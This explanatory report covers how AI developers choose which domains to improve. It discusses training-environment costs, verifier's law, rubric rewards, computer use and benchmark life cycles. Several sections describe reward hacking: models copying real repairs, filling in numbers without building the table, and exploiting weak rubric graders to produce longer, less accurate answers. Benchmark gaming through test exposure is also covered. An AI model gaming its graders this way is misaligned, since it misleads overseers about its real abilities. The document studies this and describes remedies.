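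Developers have another reason to improve a model's programming when they use the model in their own work. In the earlier example, where a point of improvement in programming earned $3 million, the developer turned to law once a unit of effort in programming brought less than two thirds of a point. If each point in programming also saved the developer $1 million in its own research, it would continue until a unit brought less than half a point. Programming would then receive more effort, even though customers paid no more for it and it was no easier to improve.

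The size of the saving is uncertain. Customer prices overstate what the developer pays to run a model, and producing a lot of code does not necessarily speed up research. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase more slowly than its measures of agent use. In the six months before its report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Epoch AI examined contributions to Codex's own code and treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

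Even a small saving could influence a developer that expects it to grow. The benefit also reaches other domains, since agents that build training tasks or find faults in experiments can help develop models for law as well as for programming. Some later progress outside coding may therefore depend on earlier effort in coding.

### A supplier's account of diverging developers

Companies that sell training data see some of the developers' choices directly. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, interviewed Chetan Rane, who runs work on agents and training environments at Scale AI, a supplier to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, among others. Rane said that developers had all been trying to build basic intelligence a year earlier, but that some were now pursuing coding, others the enterprise market and others perhaps consumers. More than half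 of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before.

Rane has a commercial interest in this account because Scale AI sells the field-specific training tasks that developers need in order to specialise. He also said that there are fundamental limits to how far gains from reinforcement learning extend to unfamiliar tasks. If he is right, developers have to buy tasks for each new domain. He named no developers and gave no amounts.

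Events since he spoke in February 2026 only partly fit his account. By the autumn, OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for programmers, though ChatGPT had mostly attracted people who wanted questions answered or help with writing. That looks more like the convergence that Raman and colleagues predict for developers with similar methods. Developers could still diverge in other domains while all competing in coding.

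### Whether demand or capability came first

Developers may have seen that businesses would pay for software work and trained their models for it, which made the models better at coding. Alternatively, models may have turned out to be good at code first, and revenue from customers who noticed then paid for further work. Revenue and effort reinforce each other in both accounts, so only the timing of early events can help to distinguish them.

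Those dates give some support to the idea that existing capability prompted the push toward coding. GPT-3 could write simple programs although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that. Its training text came largely from the internet, which contains a great deal of code. OpenAI could therefore see early signs of what further work might bring. But some demand was already visible, since smaller companies such as Tabnine were selling code completion before GPT-3 came out.

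Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on training for coding with attracting its business customers, so the focus came before most of the revenue. With $41 million in annual revenue, the company was not responding to the billions that coding later earned, but it could have been responding to the demand it expected. Copilot was already on sale and had shown that programmers would pay even for limited help. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion in December, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Claude Code did not yet exist, so it cannot explain that increase, although it may explain much of the later growth.

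Businesses employed millions of programmers and wanted cheaper software well before 2021. That need hardly changed, so it cannot explain why sales of AI coding tools took off when they did. Better models and products can explain the timing, but much of the improvement came from AI developers working on coding, so the timing does not show that coding was intrinsically easy for AI.

Demand explains progress after 2024 better than progress before it. By then, competitors had seen from Anthropic's growth how much coding could earn, and several large technology companies put more effort into their own tools. OpenAI's researchers began using agents heavily only in 2026, so this internal demand cannot have caused the progress of earlier years, though the hope of automating research may have influenced earlier plans.

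Strong demand and long investment were evidently not enough to make driving improve as quickly as coding. Demand was large from the beginning because a driverless car would save transport companies one of their largest costs. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, but its successor, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix only in 2020. The coding assistant Copilot went from preview to sale in one year.

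However, the comparison between coding and driving exaggerates the difference in difficulty. A coding assistant was worth buying even when it often failed, because a programmer can discard the bad suggestions and still gain from the good ones. A driverless car that often fails has no commercial value and can kill people. Driverless cars therefore had to become extremely reliable before they earned any revenue, while sales of coding assistants could fund further improvement almost from the start.

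Computer use is a weaker test. Its potential market includes most office work and its time horizons were far shorter than those in software, but METR found that time horizons in the two domains were growing at similar rates. Competition mathematics is more informative because it is the opposite case to driving. Hardly anyone pays for solutions to olympiad problems, yet AI systems reached gold-medal level. Fast progress therefore does not require strong commercial demand for the task itself, at least where answers are easy to check and success brings prestige.

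## What developers buy when they invest in a domain

Developers that want a model to improve in a domain increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, which requires tasks and an environment to attempt them in. A training environment consists of a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, and the actions the model can take in it. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Developers build some environments themselves and buy others, and the prices they pay are among the few public clues to what it costs to work on a domain.

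Barber and Denain published the most detailed account of this trade in an Epoch AI newsletter in January 2026. They gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers. Some of them sell environments, and the article doesn't name them, so the prices they gave are informed estimates rather than records of sales.

### How a job becomes a training task

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on two tasks. The coding task is to fix a bug in a software project so that a failing test passes. The spreadsheet task is to turn a list of sales into a pivot table that summarises revenue by region.

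For the coding task, the workplace and a record of how programmers fixed the fault already exist. The developer takes the project as it stood just before the repair and uses the programmers' own tests as the grader. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the makers of a benchmark called SWE-rebench automated this work. They started with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects on GitHub and removed those that programmers had never adopted or that lacked a clear description or tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests. The program kept a task only if at least one test failed before the repair, every failing test passed afterwards and no other test broke. This process produced 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the original changes, without anyone having to write them by hand.

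Developers can produce more coding tasks by having a model plant faults in working code. Private code is another source. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, data suppliers spend huge sums on companies' repositories, which record both faults and the engineers' repairs. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just for their code.

The spreadsheet task takes more work to build. Engineers first program a copy of Excel that works well enough for the model to practise on. Someone who knows the work supplies realistic sales data, an instruction and a correct table. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often contains only one task, because setting up a repository is cheap. Copies are also easy to get wrong. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training.

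Developers often find the experts through data firms such as Mercor and Surge. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). The experts may write tasks, expected solutions and scoring rules, and some also grade the model's answers. A program can grade a pivot table by comparing it with the correct one, but a slide presentation has no single correct version, so a supplier might hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria with a score for each.

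The supplier then checks whether a model can engage in what researchers call reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the job. In the coding task, the model could copy the real repair if the supplier left later versions of the project in the repository. In the spreadsheet task, a grader that checked only the final numbers would also reward a model that typed them in without building a table. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality. One founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

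The difficulty of each task also needs adjusting, because a model learns nothing from a task it always or never completes. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, or a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. If the pivot table task were too easy, an expert could misspell some of the region names so that the model had to clean the data first.

During training, the model attempts each task many times. Staff inspect the attempts, repair faulty tasks and graders, and train again. Once the model completes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace it with a harder one. The environment lasts longer than the individual tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse website copies for later models and feed records of old attempts into earlier stages of training. A developer's current spending on a domain therefore understates the effort behind its model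 if the company has been building environments for years.

### A budget for 10,000 tasks

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. In rare cases, an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website also costs about $20,000, a figure Barber and Denain take from Kourabi and Patel's publication, SemiAnalysis. A good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000, though only one interviewee gave this estimate.

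If 200 tasks share one copy, the copy adds between $100 and $1,500 to the cost of each task. The table uses these prices to estimate what a developer would spend on 10,000 tasks in a domain such as office work. Its figure for computing power, $2,400 per task, is an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells training environments.

| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 10,000 tasks and their graders | $2 million | $20 million |
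| Building 50 copies of websites or programs | $1 million | $15 million |
| Computing power for training | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $27 million | $59 million |

In this budget the computing power costs more than the tasks, even at the highest task price. However, Mechanize's estimate depends on several assumptions. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, calculated it as follows:

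500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

The $24 million estimate for computing power assumes a projected attempt length. Erdil and colleagues put the average attempt at the most advanced tasks at around 100,000 tokens in August 2025, and expected it to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, computing power would cost $480 per task over the task's lifetime, or $4.8 million for all 10,000 tasks.

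The price per token is also open to question, because Erdil and colleagues used what customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent only $2.4 billion on serving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A developer with idle chips could therefore train for a fraction of the estimate. But Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has. If so, training takes chips away from paying customers, and the customer price is a reasonable measure of what the developer gives up.

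Erdil and colleagues use the estimate to argue that developers should pay more for tasks. If training on a task costs $2,400, they reason, a developer gains little by buying a poor task for $100, because it wastes the computing power. That makes sense if expensive tasks are much better, but the article doesn't measure the difference, and Mechanize profits if developers accept the argument. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported lower prices.

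The cost of an attempt also varies between domains. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, compared with $480 in Mechanize's calculation. The same budget would buy far less training in laboratory biology than in coding, even if the model learned as much from each attempt.

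Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to tasks cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. A developer may thus spend $5 million on tasks that would cost $1 million without exclusivity. The extra $4 million keeps the tasks from competitors but doesn't improve the buyer's model, so spending is an imperfect measure of effort.

### From mathematics and code to office work

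Reinforcement learning of this kind started with mathematics and coding. Mathematics tasks are cheap because most require only a question and an answer that a program can check, with no simulated workplace. But by January 2026, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and another said training on it helped less with other skills. Coding remained a major source of demand, and its environments had become more realistic, with some including the tools programmers use to discuss and assign work.

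Suppliers expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and preparing slides. One founder said developers look for work that is both valuable and measurable, and that office work is both. This forecast comes from people who sell environments, but it is consistent with the buying habits that Kourabi and Patel describe. They report that Anthropic was still buying mainly for coding but had made computer use a high priority and was increasing its work on biology. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost only $6 million.

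Google owns many of the programs that other developers have to copy, including spreadsheet, document and email services, and it sees how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computing power on post-training as on pre-training for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They thought the amount used on post-training for Gemini 3 was still small compared with what other developers used. Easy access to these programs evidently did not lead Google to train its models heavily to use them, at least at first.

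This shift is also relevant to the large gap between computer use and software in METR's time horizons. Developers could extract coding tasks from existing projects, but for much of computer use, somebody had to build the software first. Computer use may therefore have started late partly because of the cost of preparing tasks, an obstacle that more spending can remove.

### Suppliers and their customers

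More than 35 companies were selling environments by January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel. Almost all were young firms with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. Anthropic bought from more than a dozen of them and was often a new supplier's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic wanted many suppliers to compete so that prices would fall. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was hiring its own team to avoid paying the suppliers' profit margins.

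Larger firms that used to sell mainly human-written answers and ratings have entered the same market. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor's revenue in the first half of the year was $614 million, about 91% of it from AI developers (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information). Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to the experts it hired. In November investors valued the company at $20 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*). None of these figures separates environments from Mercor's other work.

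Some of the same firms also sell to developers in China. In November 2026 ChinaTalk identified at least nine American suppliers with Chinese customers and obtained data showing that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* summarises a Forbes investigation in which industry sources estimated that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. This estimate covers all kinds of data work, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* notes that the sources give no separate figure for environments.

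A supplier can resell a finished environment at almost no extra cost, and has reason to do so quickly because the environment loses value as models improve. Chinese developers have reportedly bought the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they know those products work. A developer that does this avoids spending money on products that don't work, and may catch up for less than the first developer spent. Resale could also make competitors' strengths more alike, even if none of them copied another's priorities.

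### How much developers spend on each domain

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, the largest sum reported for them. The investment firm Wing VC's undated *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments much lower, in the tens of millions of dollars a year. The two figures may be compatible if Anthropic spent far less than it had discussed, or if it spent most of the money on other domains, other suppliers or its own staff.

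A billion dollars would have bought 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, and by Mechanize's estimate, training on them would have taken another $1.2 billion in computing power. Anthropic could have afforded that. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company used at least $5.9 billion of computing power on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, and the total doesn't show how much went to coding and how much to law or office work.

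Developers have good reason to keep their purchases private, since competitors could infer from them what the developers plan to improve. When Meta bought a large stake in the data supplier Scale AI in 2025, several other developers mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta couldn't see which data they wanted most. In March 2026, hackers claimed to have stolen data from Mercor. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that within days Meta paused its contracts with the company, reportedly because the theft might have exposed how developers build their models.

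Developers know more than outsiders about what their spending achieves. Some Chinese companies now train models with and without a purchased dataset, calculate the return and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Repeating such experiments across domains would directly measure improvement per unit of effort, which outsiders can't do from revenue figures or the number of suppliers.

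Published task counts aren't enough to estimate a developer's spending either. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its model V3.2. At $200 to $2,000 each, these would have cost between about $5 million and $49 million, but a developer that extracts tasks automatically from public code could pay far less. An outsider who doesn't know how a company obtained its tasks and how much computing power it used on them could overestimate its spending on coding several times over.

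## Whether checkable rewards are found or built

Developers found ready-made graders for programming in existing projects, but they have to build graders for office work. If they can buy good ones, part of programming's lead exists only because its graders were available earlier. Programming would be intrinsically easier to improve if no amount of money could supply good graders for office work.

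### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives a reason to think that domains differ by nature. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone with the completed grid can check it quickly. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits the general population.

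Wei's verifier's law holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
- Low noise: the score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the grader can rank solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them.

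Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests large numbers of candidate solutions, works on problems that have all five. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

Developers can pay for some of these properties, but often not for fast feedback. A developer could fund a larger trial of the diet, but if the harm takes ten years to appear, the score will take ten years too. Wei believes fast feedback is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

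His evidence for the law is weaker than the reasoning behind it. He notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved them so far. But he also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few tasks that are hard to check and can't be used to judge how quickly AI improved at them. The law also predicts success only on tasks that are possible to solve, so a checkable task on which AI makes no progress doesn't refute it. The way reinforcement learning works provides a better argument.

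### How a model learns from a score

Suppose a developer is training a model to fix a bug. The model attempts the repair 64 times, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a score of 1 or 0. The training procedure then changes the model to make the steps in attempts that scored above average more likely and the steps in those that scored below average less likely.

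A common version of this procedure, called GRPO, gives each attempt a weight:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the attempt's score, r̄ the group's average score and s the standard deviation. If 32 of the 64 attempts pass, each pass has a weight of +1 and each failure −1. If only one passes, it has a weight of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so a rare success has a large influence. If all 64 pass or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

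How much the scores vary depends on the pass rate p. Because a score of 1 or 0 equals its own square, the variance is

Var(r) = E[r²] − (E[r])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model passes half the time, and falls to 0.0196 at a pass rate of 2% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. The same formula gives the slope of the pass rate against the log-odds of success, so a training step that raises the log-odds by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%, but only 0.2 points at 2% and 0.01 at 0.1%.

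The model also needs at least one success to learn from. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 73% at a pass rate of 2% and about 6% at 0.1%. At 0.1%, the model would need about 1,290 attempts to reach 73%. By Mechanize's estimate of $480 for 64 attempts, those attempts would cost about $9,700 for one task in one training run.

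A model can therefore learn almost nothing from a perfectly checkable task if it is too weak to succeed even occasionally. Developers can help by adding easier tasks. One person who spoke to Barber and Denain suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest ones become learnable after some training. In mathematics, people have already written problems at every level from primary school to research. In a domain without such a range, a developer has to create the easier tasks first. Progress there could look slow for years and then speed up once models begin to succeed in a few percent of attempts, even though checking a solution was always easy.

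### Graders that developers build

Wei also explains how preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key lets anyone check the final answer to a competition problem, and enough test cases let a program check code that would take a person hours to read. Mathematics and programming are easy to check partly because people wrote these keys and tests.

An answer key is little help in checking a proof, because a proof can take many correct forms. Formal proof languages such as Lean let a program check every step instead. But someone first has to translate the theorem into the language, and if they translate it wrongly, the program may approve a proof of the wrong statement.

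Programming looks easier to check than it is, because tests mostly measure whether code works, not whether other programmers will be able to maintain it. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass a project's tests, although some are better designed than others. According to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, verification might even prove harder than training the models.

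For work without exact answers, developers can write a rubric and have another AI model apply it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrecting.

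The rubric offers 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for the safe dose, 4 for explaining why the first dose is smaller, 3 for showing the calculation, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting a test result. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of points earned:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where w_j is the number of points for criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Partial credit lets the model learn even when none of its answers is fully correct.

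Adding up rubric points can also reward the wrong answer. A response that applied the formula and used the patient's data, but recommended the full 780, would earn 8 of the 22 points and lose one for ignoring the risk of overcorrection. A response that gave only the safe dose would earn 5. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the rubric and give a single overall mark, which worked best.

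### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on part of the benchmark and held back 1,000 conversations for testing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers during training.

| What the model learned from | Test score |
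|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| The grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| The grader's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points compared with the plain mark, and the two together added 12. A model given a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. Developers may therefore need experts mainly for the reference answers, which would make medical graders cheaper to build.

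GPT-4o-mini also graded answers in the paper's main tests, so the trained models may partly have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. But rubric training also beat training on plain marks, by up to 7% in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that needs no such grader.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined how far such gains can be trusted. Like Gunjal and most of her colleagues, they work at Scale AI. They trained a version of the same small model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. Three of the strongest models available then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

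With the weak grader, the reward rose steadily but the check scores soon levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three checking models rejected 39% of the points the answers had newly gained. By the end they rejected 65%. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. In a typical error, the grader gave full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With the stronger grader, the share of rejected points stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

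HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. They peaked partway through training with the weak grader and then lost a quarter of their gain, but kept rising until the end with the stronger one. So developers can reduce the problem by paying for a better grader.

The rubrics had a flaw that a better grader could not fix. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they compared answers without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

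About 90% of the points in these rubrics were for including something in the answer, and only 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer can go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness when removing the criteria for common mistakes made no difference to their model's score. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that all their checks rely on AI models, which may share the graders' mistakes, and that they ran each training setup only once.

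The type of a grader's error matters as well as its size. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Random errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a bias toward long or flattering answers always raises their scores, so more training makes the answers longer or more flattering.

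Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model cannot rely on the same ones. Dropping 30% to 50% worked best and reduced the problem without much loss of reward on the training domain. *RubricArmor* (2026) found that rubrics a model writes directly from a question can give full marks to a poor answer, and it aims to improve them. Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others worked better than using either alone.

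Developers can therefore pay to create a usable score for medical advice. But the same effort probably improves medical advice less than it improves programming, because developers have to pay for experts and strong graders, and some of the apparent gains aren't real.

### Why computer use lagged

Computer use is a good test of verifier's law because its results are often easy to check. For example, a program can look up whether an order went through or a form arrived. Yet in METR's study, AI models had far shorter time horizons in computer use than in software.

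In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a domain must be replayable as well as checkable for AI to improve quickly in it. In a replayable domain, many agents can attempt the same task in parallel from an identical starting state. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a programming project, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

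Training agents on live websites would cause problems even if the owners welcomed them. If 64 agents tried to book the last seat on a flight, the first to finish would get it and the others would fail, however well they did the job. Training would then reinforce whatever the winner happened to do. If each agent had its own copy of the website, the seat would be available every time, and differences in score would reflect what the agents did.

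Patel presents replayability as a separate condition, but others had already included it in the idea of a verifiable task. Willison (2025) quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's definition, which requires an environment to allow new attempts, allow many of them and reward each one automatically. Rodriguez (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, argues that mathematics, code and board games meet all the conditions for successful training, while computer use and robotics meet only one or two.

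Replayability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Patel also mentions that pre-training data contains much less high-quality visual material than text, and that video quickly fills a model's context window. Copies of websites alone would not solve either problem. Developers with limited staff also had a commercial reason to work on coding first. Patel doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

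He accepts that developers can make computer use replayable by copying applications, but considered this slow and labour-intensive. He expected rapid progress once AI could build accurate copies itself. Several research groups had already started on this:

- *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to copy real websites and write the scripts that reset them.
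- *Weblica* (2026) used Claude Code to create 2,560 training websites, which supported 44,227 tasks. The sites ran locally and took only about 50 to 150 milliseconds to reset or respond.
- *CUA-Gym* (2026) had coding agents produce the instruction, the environment and the grader together, which had previously required human experts. It attributes the slower progress in computer use to a shortage of checkable training tasks.

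Other groups avoid the live web in different ways. *MintAct* (2026) trained an agent partly on recorded browsing sessions that could be replayed offline.

Easily built copies of websites leave out much of what makes real software difficult. The Weblica sites have no server behind them and store information, such as the contents of a shopping basket, only in the browser. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that shallow environments add little, however many attempts a model makes in them. Its developers used a coding agent to build six more detailed applications, including email, a calendar and a marketplace. These cover tasks that require a login, change saved data or can't be undone. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that training worked better when its system checked that each task was possible and based rewards on the website's internal records.

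Skills learned on copies of websites can carry over to the real ones. *WebHarbor* (2026) trained a small model on local copies, and the model performed about as well as leading open-source agents on the live web. The comparison didn't include the strongest commercial systems, but the result is evidence that imperfect copies can be useful for training.

The lag in computer use therefore seems to have arisen partly because people had to build the training material. Coding agents can now do some of that work, so earlier effort on coding has probably made effort on computer use more productive.

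### Outcomes that nobody can repeat

Copies help less with Patel's other examples: building a business, winning a court case, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which speech affected the outcome. Current training methods need many attempts to learn anything, so a single result is of little use.

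Trading may be the easiest of the four. A developer can replay years of past prices in minutes, as long as the AI's trades would have been too small to affect them. But a strategy that made money on old prices may fail when the market changes. A simulated jury or electorate is useful only if it responds as real people would, and checking that takes real trials and elections.

Driving is less extreme, because a company can test many cars at once and learn from each trip. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss two limits on such testing. Developers have to wait for failures to occur in real conditions, and people may be reluctant to take part before the system is reliable. A larger fleet shortens the wait but exposes more people to early mistakes.

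Developers may not need to train directly on work of this kind. Patel says they are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills that also apply to business and politics. He considers it an open question whether this will work.

The table compares the domains by what developers can use immediately, what they can build, and what they cannot get quickly or repeatedly, however much they spend.

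| Domain | What comes free | What developers can build, and the cost | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Published problems with answers | Formal versions of problems, which take skilled work to translate | Very little |
| Programming | Public code, tests and records of repairs | More tests and tasks, mostly at $200 to $2,000 per task | Quick evidence of whether a design will last for years |
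| Computer use | Results that a program can often check | Copies of websites and applications, at about $20,000 to $300,000 each and probably less with coding agents | Unlimited practice on live websites |
| Medical advice | Published questions, some with reference answers | Rubrics and reference answers, at the cost of experts' time and a strong grader | Quick evidence of long-term effects on patients |
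| Laboratory biology | Published results | New experiments, at hundreds or thousands of dollars each | Fast results from slow biological processes |
| Driving | Public road rules and maps | Simulators and test fleets, at high cost | Quick evidence about rare accidents |
| Trading | Past prices | Replays of old markets, at low cost | The market's response to large trades, and future conditions |
| Business, court cases and elections | Records of past outcomes | Simulations, which are expensive to check against reality | The same case repeated with a different decision |

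## How a popular benchmark attracts targeted optimization

A benchmark gives developers a task description and a grader, which they would otherwise have to build or buy. A popular benchmark also has an audience that notices who scores highest. Both are reasons for developers to do targeted optimization, which is work meant to raise the score on a particular benchmark or on tasks built to resemble it.

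### The life cycle of a benchmark

A successful benchmark usually goes through publication, adoption, imitation, saturation and replacement. Researchers first publish a set of tasks that current models mostly fail. Developers then report scores on these tasks when they release models, because customers and journalists want numbers they can compare. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that the winners gain recognition, downloads, citations and public trust. Once most developers report a score, a developer that leaves it out invites suspicion.

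A published benchmark also shows developers how to make similar tasks, so they can train a model on thousands of them without using the test's own questions. Scores then rise until the best models fail too few questions to be told apart, or until most of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. Developers move on to a harder benchmark, which often has a similar format, so their models have already had some relevant practice.

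On an Epoch AI podcast, the host said that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, gave the science test GPQA as an example of a durable one. Its makers wrote it in late 2023, and he thinks models took two years to saturate it. It was expensive to make because several experts had to review each question and try out one another's questions.

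Burnham thinks a saturated benchmark still has some value, since a perfect score is evidence of what models can do. But the benchmark can no longer measure how fast they are improving.

### Five ways to raise a score

Suppose a model's score on a software repair benchmark rises from 40% to 60%. The gain could have come from any of five sources, and some are worth much more to a customer than others.

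| Source of the gain | Example | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Better general skill | A larger model reasons better about most subjects | Better results in many kinds of work |
| Practice on the domain | The model trained on faults from many projects and programming languages | Better programming, including on private code |
| Practice on the task format | The model learned to turn a short fault report into a small change to a Python project | Better results on work that arrives in the same form |
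| Exposure to the test items | The model saw the actual repairs during training | Almost nothing, because programmers have already fixed those faults |
| A harness fitted to the test | The software around the model searches files and retries in a way that suits the benchmark | Better results only with similar software on similar tasks |

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it runs every model in the same setup so that differences in harness don't affect the ranking. This makes the comparison fairer, but a customer may use a different harness that suits one model better than another.

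Answer format alone can change a benchmark score considerably. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". The score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout on the company's combined index rose from 36 to 43 with no change to the model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A developer could have produced a similar gain by training Scout to use the expected phrasing, and users would have noticed little difference.

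New questions in the same format would expose a model that had memorised the old ones. To detect a model that had only practised the format, a tester would have to change the format as well.

### SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench went through the whole cycle between 2023 and early 2026. Each task comes from a fault that programmers reported and repaired in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and two sets of hidden tests grade its changes. The first set contains tests that the old code fails and a correct repair should pass. The second checks that the repair broke nothing else, using tests that the old code already passes. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test.

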